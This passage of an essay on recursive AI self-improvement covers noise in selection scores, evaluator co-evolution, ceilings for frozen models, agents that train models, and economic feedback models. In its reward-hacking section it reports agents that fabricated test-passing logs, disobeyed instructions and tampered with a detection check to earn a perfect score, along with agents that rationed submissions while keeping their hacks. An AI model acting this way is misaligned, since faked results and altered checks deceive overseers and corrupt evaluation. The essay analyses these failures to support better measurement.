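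In the same paper, stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results. If that is also true of AIDE²'s tasks, even a much better improver would make little difference to the final grade, so the effect that the ignition test was meant to detect would be small.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit the prompts and procedures its own improver uses. The improver runs on Claude Opus 5.5. A fixed check accepts a new version only if its scores do not fall noticeably on either of two task sets and it costs at most 1.5 times as much as the current version. A person must review any new version with a gain above 0.3 before the system can use it.

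## Can the measured gains be trusted?

AIDE² and the other systems described so far keep or discard each change according to a score. They have no other way to tell an improvement from a mistake, so they keep a change that doesn't help if it scores well. Some scoring errors are random, as when an ordinary agent gets a lucky score. Researchers can correct for these with repeated runs and held-out tasks. Reward hacking is harder to correct, because an agent that exploits a flaw in the test can get the same undeserved score every time. Both problems are most serious in research whose quality nobody can score reliably.

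### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose an improver writes 100 scaffolds that are all equally good, with a true score of 0.70, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Most of the scores will fall between 0.66 and 0.74, but the highest will average about 0.75. The winner will look 0.05 better than it is. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

overstatement ≈ e(n) × σ / √r

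where σ is the standard deviation of one run's score and r is the number of runs per candidate. The factor e(n) is how far the highest of n random draws lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With σ = 0.02, the overstatement is:

| Runs per candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
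| 1 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Researchers can instead rerun only the winner, which takes less compute than testing every candidate 16 times. The new score did not affect which candidate won, so on average it will equal the true 0.70. They should report the new score alone, because averaging it with the lucky 0.75 would give 0.725 on average, which is still too high.

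Usually some candidates are better than others, so the winner's lead over the average candidate is part quality and part luck. If true scores have a standard deviation of τ and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, the real share of the lead averages τ² / (τ² + σ²). With τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, that is one-fifth. The best of 100 candidates would appear to lead by 0.056, but its lead on a retest would typically be only 0.011.

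AIDE²'s main run raised the grade by 0.075 over 99 rewrites, and a rough estimate suggests luck could explain perhaps a quarter of that rise. If the noise in the grade had a standard deviation of 0.007, the top of the range its developers gave, the best of 99 equally good agents would score about 0.018 above the average by chance.

Repeated runs do not correct for overfitting. A scaffold with a rule that happens to suit three of the selection tasks will benefit from that rule in every run. Testing on held-out tasks can expose this, as the full Polyglot benchmark did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but many studies don't do it. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, notes that the average gain of 14.5% reported for HarnessX, a system that rewrites scaffolds, was measured entirely on the tasks used in the search. Held-out tasks also lose their value if researchers try ten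 designs on them and report the best.

A lucky score does more damage in a loop that builds on its winners. Suppose the current agent's true and recorded scores are both 0.70. A rewrite with a true score of 0.69 gets a lucky 0.73, so the system accepts it. The next rewrite is a real improvement, with a true score of 0.71. It would have had a 69% chance of beating the old record, but has only a 16% chance of beating the new one. The system now has a worse agent and will reject most real improvements to it, so on a graph the agent would appear to have reached its limit.

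Lucky scores are rare in any one round but likely in a long search. A rewrite with a true score of 0.69 has about a 2% chance of scoring 0.73 or more, but among 100 such rewrites there is a 90% chance that at least one will. Retesting the current best agent from time to time would bring its recorded score back to about 0.69. An archive of earlier agents also helps, because the system can return to one of them.

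### Reward hacking

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers found reward hacking when they tried to make its agents more honest. Sakana AI reports that agents sometimes claimed to have tested their code when they had not, and made up a record of the tests passing. An agent could later read this record and take it as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers wrote a check to detect made-up tool use and had the system try to improve its score. In many cases, the agents' changes addressed the problem. In others, the agents disobeyed explicit instructions and interfered with the check so that it missed the made-up results, and one of these agents got a perfect score without fixing the problem.

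More runs would have given that agent more perfect scores. New tasks would not have exposed it either if the same check had scored them. The researchers caught it because the system records every code change. People can review the changes to 80 agents, but would struggle to review the changes to many thousands.

A more scalable safeguard is a second measurement that the agent cannot see or influence. AIDE²'s developers did this by measuring kernels inside real training code, and found less reward hacking in the evolved agents. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used a similar method on thousands of runs in which three leading models wrote kernels and other algorithms. The agents worked from a test that took little compute, and the researchers held back a separate set of realistic tasks to check whether the gains were real.

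Limiting how often an agent sees its score reduces the number of high scores due to luck but does little to prevent hacking. Anthropic let automated research agents submit unlimited predictions to a scoring service and found that this made reward hacking worse. A cap suppressed the hacks only when it was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same hacks.

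Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, treats both luck and hacking as routine problems. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a research system that checks results for reward hacks and random variation before counting a higher score as progress. On one benchmark, the best earlier solution came from a public project in which dozens of people ran hundreds of agents. Recursive had to remove "minor reward hacks" from that solution to compare it fairly, and then averaged its score over ten runs. The company also chose benchmarks with clear measures, little noise and evaluators it could strengthen against hacking. These choices make its results more trustworthy, but they also limit them to the part of AI research that is easiest to score.

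Stronger models may make the problem worse. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many cases from this year that look deliberate, and cites several sources that report increasingly complex exploits. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports the same trend among agents that cheat on benchmarks, including some in the Meta-Agent Challenge. The problem could also grow within a single search by a self-improving system, since its agents may get better at finding flaws in a test that stays the same.

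### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Even if an agent never cheats, its test can stop measuring improvement. In the University of Cambridge news article *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the PhD student Alex Iacob argues that the quality of the test limits how good the agent can become. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, for example, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that write scientific papers and used a fixed AI reviewer to score them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers it was given, so its score could no longer guide the search.

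Their alternative is to improve the evaluator along with the agents. The name comes from a 1973 hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system works as follows:

1. Each version of the program contains task agents, evaluators and an improver that can edit all of them. In the paper-writing experiment, the task agent writes papers and the evaluator accepts or rejects them.
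2. The search is divided into epochs. Within an epoch, the same frozen evaluator scores every task agent, so the scores are comparable. The system chooses which version to edit by the success of its descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.
3. At the end of each epoch, the system compares the current evaluator with new ones on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of papers that people had accepted or rejected.
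4. If a new evaluator wins, the system deletes every score the old one gave. It rescores earlier agents only when the search returns to them.

The checkpoints come after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which limits the amount of rescoring. With a budget of 1,024 evaluations, the system rescores at most 2,048 results, compared with about 525,000 if it rescored everything after every evaluation.

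The comparison in step 3 also guards against luck. If an evaluator gets S examples right and F wrong, the system ranks it by the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a cautious estimate of its true accuracy. An evaluator with 4 right out of 5 gets about 0.42, and one with 70 right out of 100 gets about 0.62, so the second ranks higher because it was tested on more examples. The system can still replace an evaluator with a worse one. If every estimate is within η of the true accuracy, the old evaluator's estimate may be η too low and the new one's η too high, so the replacement can be up to 2η less accurate.

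#### Results

Either of the new system's leads over the baseline could be due to chance. The baseline was a version of Hyperagents that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and a fixed evaluator. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the new system used an AI code reviewer as well as the usual tests. Its best agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the baseline's solved 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, the new system's agent scored 71.7% and the baseline's scored 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, although the new system found its agent with fewer tokens.

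The gains in paper writing were much larger. Four AI reviewers each judged 100 papers from each writer. The table shows the percentage they accepted.

| Writer | Sakana AI's reviewer | Hyperagents reviewer | Baseline's reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen, best found | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

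The Red Queen writers did better with every reviewer, so they had not merely learned to score well with their own. But no person judged the papers, and the reviewers disagreed widely. The best writer's papers had a 5% chance of acceptance with one reviewer and an 86% chance with another. We can't tell from these results whether the papers were good.

The results for mathematical proofs give more reason for caution. The best Red Queen prover got full marks from its own grader on 60% of 20 olympiad problems, but on only 40% and 45% from the other two graders. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the proofs from an existing human-designed prover. The gap between the Red Queen prover's own grader and the other two is only three or four problems, but it is what we would expect if the prover had partly learned to satisfy its own grader. With that grader's scores excluded, the two provers'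 averages were almost equal, at 4.03 and 4.08 out of 7, while the baseline's was 3.60.

In *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), a blog post about the project, the researchers describe these as early results from short searches. They expect the benefit to compound in longer runs, as each generation of agents faces a stricter evaluator, but they have not yet tested this at scale.

#### Where the human judgement goes

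The Red Queen Gödel Machine needs less human judgement during the search, because people do not have to score each new paper or proof. But it still depends on the human judgements in the anchor, and the evaluators can drift if those are noisy or biased. Good judgements keep the evaluators accurate but, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, also limit them to distinctions that the anchor can measure.

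The researchers tried to get past this limit by adding a second goal. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, so the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI papers, but it agreed with human decisions on only 80% of papers, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

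Nobody established how good the AI papers were, so we can't tell whether this is an improvement. If they were worse than the human papers, equal acceptance rates are still too generous. If some were excellent, the new goal rewarded the reviewer for rejecting them. People had decided that the reviewer should treat both groups equally, so they were now using their judgement to choose the anchor and the goal rather than to score individual papers.

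### Research that is hard to score

Human judgement is a reliable anchor only to the extent that people agree. Anthropic notes that people often disagree on the tasks that are hardest to verify, where their judgement has to serve as the ground truth. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement by asking ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

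At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Researchers disagreed most often because they had different expectations about what would work and weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal.

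The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the first researcher's preference 77% of the time. Agreement on ordinary proposals would be lower, because these pairs are the clearest cases.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, but the best of 19 independent guessers would also average about 60% on 92 pairs. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount in a second format. The other 18 models all scored within two standard errors of chance, where one standard error is about 5 points.

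One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might improve both. But some of the models' errors look systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

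A self-improving loop may need a far more accurate evaluator than this. Suppose a share q of proposed changes are improvements, the rest do equal harm, and the evaluator judges each change correctly with probability p. The loop makes progress on average only if it accepts more good changes than bad ones:

q × p > (1 − q) × (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1 − q

If half the proposed changes are good, an evaluator with 60% accuracy is enough for slow progress. If only one in ten is good, the evaluator must be right more than 90% of the time for the agent to improve. With 77% accuracy in that second case, the loop would accept 77 good changes and 207 bad ones out of every 1,000 proposed, and the agent would get worse. Good changes can be rare even in a successful search. AIDE² accepted only 7 of its 99 rewrites. Combining several judgements would raise accuracy if their errors were independent,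 but not if the judges shared a bias.

AI does much better on questions that experiments can answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human expert attempts with 2.3 times less experimental computation, though the size of this lead is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). AI agents have also made progress on the safety problems that are easiest to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that their agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy.

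Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, but TasteVal supplies the problem and tests only the experimental work. A self-improving system could therefore become much better at solving assigned problems while researchers had no reliable way to tell whether it chose better problems.

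## How far can a scaffold go if the model never changes?

The fifth premise of the modern argument is that self-improvement doesn't hit a ceiling while the gains are still small. A frozen model probably does impose a ceiling, but nobody has measured how high it is. Benchmark scores that level off are little evidence of its height, because any score with a maximum has to level off. A system can get past the ceiling by changing the model. AI agents can now train small models, though not yet as well as the companies that made those models.

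### The ceiling argument

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out the argument for an agent that revises its work in rounds. Suppose the quality of the work has a score that cannot exceed a maximum B. If the score starts at V₀ and round t adds a gain of ηₜ, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

The gains from all rounds combined can't exceed the gap between the starting score and the maximum. If the score starts at 0.40 and the maximum is 0.90, the gap is 0.50, so at most 50 rounds can add 0.01 or more. The same reasoning applies to any other size of gain, so the gains must shrink towards zero.

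The inequality limits the total but not the path. These gains also add up to 0.50:

0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.10, 0.05, 0.025, …

Each of the first four gains is double the one before, and together they add 0.30. The later gains halve each time and add 0.20 in total. During the first four rounds, an observer who compared each gain with the last would have reason to think the system was taking off. Gains can therefore compound for a time even under a ceiling, and if the ceiling is high, that period could matter a great deal.

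Shrinking gains do not prove a ceiling, either. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number, although it takes 31 terms to pass 4 and more than 12,000 to pass 10. If a scaffold's gains shrank this way, someone who saw only the first few rounds could easily mistake the slow growth for a plateau.

### Why progress might not slow steadily

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also claim that an agent gradually uses up the good changes it can reach if the set of reachable changes stays the same. But rewriting the scaffold might enlarge that set even while the model stays frozen. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs one test in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check fixes it couldn't check before, so its gains might pick up again. With a frozen model, progress would still reach a ceiling eventually, but it wouldn't necessarily slow steadily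 before then.

They conclude that AI companies could miss a large change in ability that comes from a scaffold rewriting itself between safety audits, because companies mostly reassess a system after further training.

The inequality is proved, and so is its counterpart: if every gain stays above some fixed size, quality passes any ceiling. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the algebra. The application to AI agents rests on two assumptions that Lean cannot check:

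- Rewriting a scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes without altering the model.
- For any given model, there is a maximum quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

The assumption about reachable changes is easy to accept in simple cases. For example, adding a command line lets an agent run programs and find runtime bugs it would otherwise miss. It is less clear that an agent can keep making additions like this one.

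The proof depends mostly on assuming a maximum, which is the same as assuming that a frozen model has a ceiling. This is trivially true for a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%. But for an open-ended measure, such as research output per dollar, the proof gives no reason to expect a ceiling, let alone a low one.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test their claim but did not run it. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds:

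1. The agent has no tools.
2. The agent can run tests.
3. The agent can also search the code.
4. The agent can also write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Each agent would attempt the same tasks in every round, even after solving them. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. They predict that coverage will level off with each of the first three scaffolds, at a higher level when a new tool extends what the agent can do. Only the fourth scaffold could raise its plateau during a run. If coverage is the same with all four, the claim is wrong for these scaffolds.

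Coverage, the share of problems an agent solves at least once in many attempts, helps distinguish what an agent can do from how reliably it does it. Suppose a new scaffold raises an agent's chance of fixing a certain bug from 10% to 60%. Its benchmark score will probably rise, but with the old scaffold the agent already had a 99.5% chance of fixing the bug at least once in 50 independent attempts. The new scaffold has made the agent more reliable at something it could already do. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50%, the gain could have come from greater reliability or from solving problems that were previously beyond the agent.

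### Plateaus on a score with a maximum

An agent can keep improving after its benchmark score levels off. If its odds of solving a task double every round, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1, its success rate rises from 50% to about 67% to 80%, and the gains keep shrinking as the rate approaches 100%.

| Round | Odds of success | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2:1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
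| 2 | 4:1 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8:1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16:1 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32:1 | 97.0% | 2.9 |

This agent's failure rate almost halves in each of the last few rounds, although its progress seems to stall on a graph of scores. Its odds of success improve as fast at the end as at the start.

*EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar levelling off in practice. Its agents spent about 38,000 hours in total on 134 tasks, learning from feedback as they worked. Their average progress followed a "log-sigmoid" curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. The curve was regular enough to forecast later scores from early ones. However, a score with a minimum and a maximum will often produce an S-shape whether or not the underlying ability has a limit.

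A plateau well below the maximum is more informative than one near it. In one case from *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), a system for training models stalled at 55.0 on LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. The system received only its overall score and could make two kinds of change: rebalancing its existing training data or adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Over seven rounds, each change moved the score by a few tenths of a point at most. The paper attributes the plateau to the system running out of kinds of change to make. If so, other kinds of change might still have improved the model.

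### Evidence from bug fixing and real development

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for diminishing returns in bug fixing. They gave two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, four rounds to fix each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite. Between rounds, the agent received either nothing from its last attempt, only its previous fix, or that fix and a list of the tests that still failed. They ran each combination of model, issue and feedback type five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

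The score was the share of tests that the best fix so far had passed. After the first attempt, Haiku's average gains per round were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033, and Sonnet's were 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029. Haiku's last two gains were almost equal, so only Sonnet's gains clearly shrank each round.

Gains could shrink like this even without a ceiling. Each run stopped once the agent had solved the task, and the researchers counted its remaining rounds as zero gain. An agent that starts with 100 bugs and fixes 30% of the remaining ones each round would fix 30, then 21, then about 15, while staying equally effective. The bugs left over also tend to be the hardest. And because the scaffold never changed, the experiment could not test whether rewriting it would have renewed the gains.

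The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. They defined a session as a series of commits, or saved sets of code changes, less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted tended to fall from commit to commit.

The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. On average, each commit was about 0.77 times as large as the one before it in the AI sessions and 0.86 times as large in the human ones. People naturally make large changes first and then polish them, so the pattern is not evidence of a limit specific to AI. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line fix can be worth more than a thousand new lines. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their data cannot show why the sessions levelled off.

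### How high could the ceiling be?

A scaffold can give a frozen model tools, memory and extra computation, so the main limits are the model's ability to generate useful next steps and to identify good results.

Some evidence suggests that changes to the scaffold can still improve the performance of current models. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system in which each model proposes and judges changes to its own scaffold, with no other model involved. These changes raised the scores of six leading models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by an average of 7.3 points. A smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, gained 8.3 points. The similar gains suggest that scaffold edits do more than repair the weaknesses of small models. But all six leading models started in the same reference scaffold, so some of their improvement may come from ordinary tuning that people have already done in the best scaffold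 for each model.

Another way to use more computation is to run several agents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that, on any one task, choosing the best of the agents' answers reaches the best single agent's ceiling and no higher, since the answer has to come from one of them. Over many tasks, though, this method can solve more than any single agent can, because different agents may be best at different tasks. If one agent can solve only tasks 1 to 50 and another only tasks 51 to 100, choosing the better answer each time solves all 100.

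The system needs a test that can identify the better answer. Without one, it can take a vote, but voting fails when most of the agents fail on the same task. In the bug-fixing experiment, the researchers treated the 30 combinations of model, feedback and repeat as separate agents. On 23 of the 55 tasks, most of these agents failed. They all used models from one company, so a more varied group might do better.

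### Changing the scaffold and the weights

A system that can also train its model can raise the ceiling itself. *SIA*, from the start-up Hexo Labs, tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the task agent. The improver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, works as follows:

1. It writes a first scaffold from a description of the task.
2. The task agent runs, and the improver reads the complete log and the scores.
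3. The improver either rewrites the scaffold or trains the model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It also picks the training method.
4. The loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Training uses LoRA, a standard technique that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of all the model's original weights. The improver can switch between scaffold edits and training at any time, but in all three experiments it edited the scaffold first and began training when scores stalled.

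The experiments covered choosing the correct criminal charge from 191 options in Chinese law, writing a fast kernel for a step in protein structure prediction, and removing noise from measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better except on the kernel task, where lower is better.

| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold edits only | Best with both | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
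| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Kernel (microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Gene activity (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Adding training to the scaffold edits helped on every task, but it also used extra computation. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the scaffold edits had reached a ceiling. A fair control would have spent the same extra computation on more scaffold edits.

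Nearly all of the final gain in the gene activity result came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values. The trained model wrote these lines, which no earlier version had included. But a scaffold could have contained the same two lines, so the scaffold search had missed an easy improvement.

In the legal task, editing the scaffold involved some training. The agent's code used a conventional text classifier, a small statistical model that learns from examples. The weights of gpt-oss-120b stayed the same, but the system had built another model to handle much of the task. The limit on what a frozen model can do is much harder to define if its scaffold may include newly trained models.

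The later rise from 50.0% to 70.1% may be partly overfitting. According to the paper, reinforcement learning scored each program on the test cases, so 70.1% is not a true held-out result. Luck alone could not explain a 20-point gain on 913 cases.

The kernel result is the best evidence for changing the weights. Scaffold edits sped up the first version of the kernel by a factor of only 1.14, and training sped it up by a further factor of 12. But a longer search or a stronger frozen model might have found similar code.

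The system in *SIA* is not fully recursive, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained the improver throughout. The paper also warns that scaffold edits and training both optimize the same fixed score, so each could come to exploit the other's weaknesses. The combination might then score well but fail when conditions change.

### Can agents train other models?

*SIA*'s designers supplied the training methods and the software to run them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do more of this work itself. A newly trained "base" model can continue a piece of text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training, the next stage, turns it into a useful assistant.

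The agent is given one of four small base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and must improve the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. It has ten hours, one powerful graphics chip and internet access. It gets no starter code or training data, so it must write the training program and find or create the data before submitting a trained model. The final score is a weighted average over all 28 combinations of model and benchmark. If an AI judge finds that the agent trained on test questions or submitted a different model, the run gets the untrained model's score.

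The table combines results from Rank and colleagues' March paper with later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper that also introduces a scaffold for this kind of work.

| Agent or comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.9 |
| Base models with examples in the prompt, no training | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2 |
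| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| The developers' own post-trained models | 51.1 |

The best agent score rose quickly, from 23.2 in March to 39.0 in November's table. That table includes no model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so agents can probably do better by now.

The early gains were the easiest. Base models often fail because they put answers in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt raise their score from 7.5 to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions. Scores above 30 are better evidence of an agent's skill at training models.

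The comparison with the developers' models also favours the agents in that an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the developers had to produce one model that was good at many things. The TrainExplorer agent's models scored 92.0 on a test of using software tools, compared with 85.0 for the developers' models, but only 11.4 on competition maths, compared with 29.2. However, the developers used thousands of hours of chip time, while the agent had ten hours for each model.

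TrainExplorer also shows that a scaffold can lead a frozen model to try a wider range of approaches. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 switched from its initial training strategy in only 9.5% of cases. TrainExplorer gives the model a searchable library of more than 300 research papers and makes it change one part of the training process at a time, so that it can tell what helped. With this scaffold, GLM-5.2 switched strategy in 37.5% of cases and scored 7.3 points higher. However, people designed the scaffold, so the result doesn't support the claim that a model can keep extending what it can do on its own.

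### Training a better trainer

Some of what an agent gains from a scaffold can also pass into the next model's weights. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded leading models training other models on 281 practice tasks. They added advice to the scaffold to prevent common mistakes, such as repeatedly trying new settings without checking why the model had failed. They then trained two smaller models on 324 successful sessions.

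One of these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8, GLM-5.2 scored 29.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4. The extra advice was no longer in the scaffold during this test, so the model had learned at least some of the behaviour the advice encouraged.

This comes closer to recursion than *SIA* does, because training made the model better at training other models. But the model learned by imitating stronger models, so the result shows a weaker model catching up, not the strongest models improving further. The models it trained in the test were also much smaller than it was. A direct test would have the model train a successor of its own size, then measure whether the successor was a better trainer.

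## How much would this speed up AI development as a whole?

On plausible assumptions, better scaffolds alone would speed up AI research by 10% to 30%. They would do much more only if the extra speed led to further improvements, which led to still more speed. Economists' models describe how strong that feedback has to be for progress to accelerate. If AI did all the research, current estimates put the feedback near that threshold, but today it seems to be well below. OpenAI and Anthropic both have evidence that AI is speeding up their work, but nobody has published how much of the speedup comes from scaffolds and how much from better models.

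### Two ways to count the gain

Suppose that designing scaffolds takes up 10% of the effort in AI research, and an automated system makes it instant. The other 90% of the work remains, so research runs

1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11 times as fast.

Now suppose instead that better scaffolds make research agents 30% more productive, and that agents do half of the work. Their half takes 1/1.3 of the time it used to, and the half that people do takes as long as before. Research runs

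1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.3) ≈ 1.13 times as fast.

The two results are close, but 1.11 is a maximum, because a better designer can't save any more time once scaffold design takes none. The 1.13 can still grow. Another 30% rise in the agents' productivity would bring it to 1.26, and it approaches 2 as the agents' half of the work becomes instant. Automated scaffold design therefore matters more for what agents can do with the new scaffolds than for the engineering time it saves.

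The gain also depends on how much of the work agents do:

| Share of the work done by agents | Speed after a 30% productivity gain | Speed if agents' work were instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.26 | 10 |
| 100% | 1.30 | no limit |

This share is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But an hour of agent time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and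 become the main bottlenecks.

One such task may be open-ended research, where the agent has to work out what to try. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents do this poorly, but adds that such research may not be essential to recursive self-improvement. If people had to keep doing even 10% of the work, research could never run more than ten times as fast, however good the scaffolds became.

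### When does software progress accelerate?

These calculations treat the gain as a single event, whereas the standard model of a software intelligence explosion adds feedback. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out that model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson also led the 2023 survey that measured scaffolds in units of training compute.

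In the model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software lets that hardware do more research, and more research produces better software. But new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns parameter, r, captures the balance:

r = number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles

This r is a different quantity from the round-to-round ratio in the earlier test for compounding, although both have their threshold at 1. If S is the level of software and R is all the research effort so far, then S grows in proportion to R^r. Since AI does the research, R grows at a rate proportional to S. Together these give

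dR/dt ∝ R^r

When r is 1, software improves exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last. The doublings get faster when r is above 1 and slower when it is below 1, although software keeps improving even then. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows the effect of different values of r if the first doubling took a year.

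| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 98 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.3 years |

The central estimate slightly favours acceleration, but the range includes both an explosion and near-stagnation. The estimate also involves a good deal of judgement. Davidson starts with Epoch AI's figure of about 1.4 for image recognition, where researchers have fairly good records of how efficiency improved, and then adjusts it, for example downwards because hardware for experiments would stop growing.

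*Do scaffolds count as software?*

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A better scaffold can count as software progress under this definition, because it may let a developer reach the same level with a model trained on less compute. But the examples given are usually about training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Davidson, however, raises his estimate of r to account for scaffolds and other techniques that improve a model after its main training.

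Scaffolds fit into the model, but the data behind r mostly come from other kinds of software. Scaffold improvements might have lower returns, especially if each new AI model absorbs part of the previous scaffold. In the AIDE² run, roughly doubling the number of rewrites after step 47 brought a clear further gain on only one of four held-out benchmarks. That would fit a low r for scaffolds around a frozen model, but some of those benchmarks have maximum scores that could limit gains, and one run is far too little data to estimate r.

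### How strong is the feedback today?

The model assumes, incorrectly, that AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Wu and eight other economists (2026), presents a more detailed model that measures each step of the loop with an elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Suppose that 1% better AI raises the effective amount of research labour by 0.5%, that 1% more labour raises research output by 0.4%, and that 1% more output improves AI by 1.2%. These figures are invented. Multiplying them gives the strength of the whole loop:

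0.5 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.24

A new scaffold that improves AI by 10% would then lead to a further gain of 2.4%, then about 0.6%, and so on, for a total of about 13%. The loop sustains itself only if the product reaches 1, and a single weak link can keep it below that.

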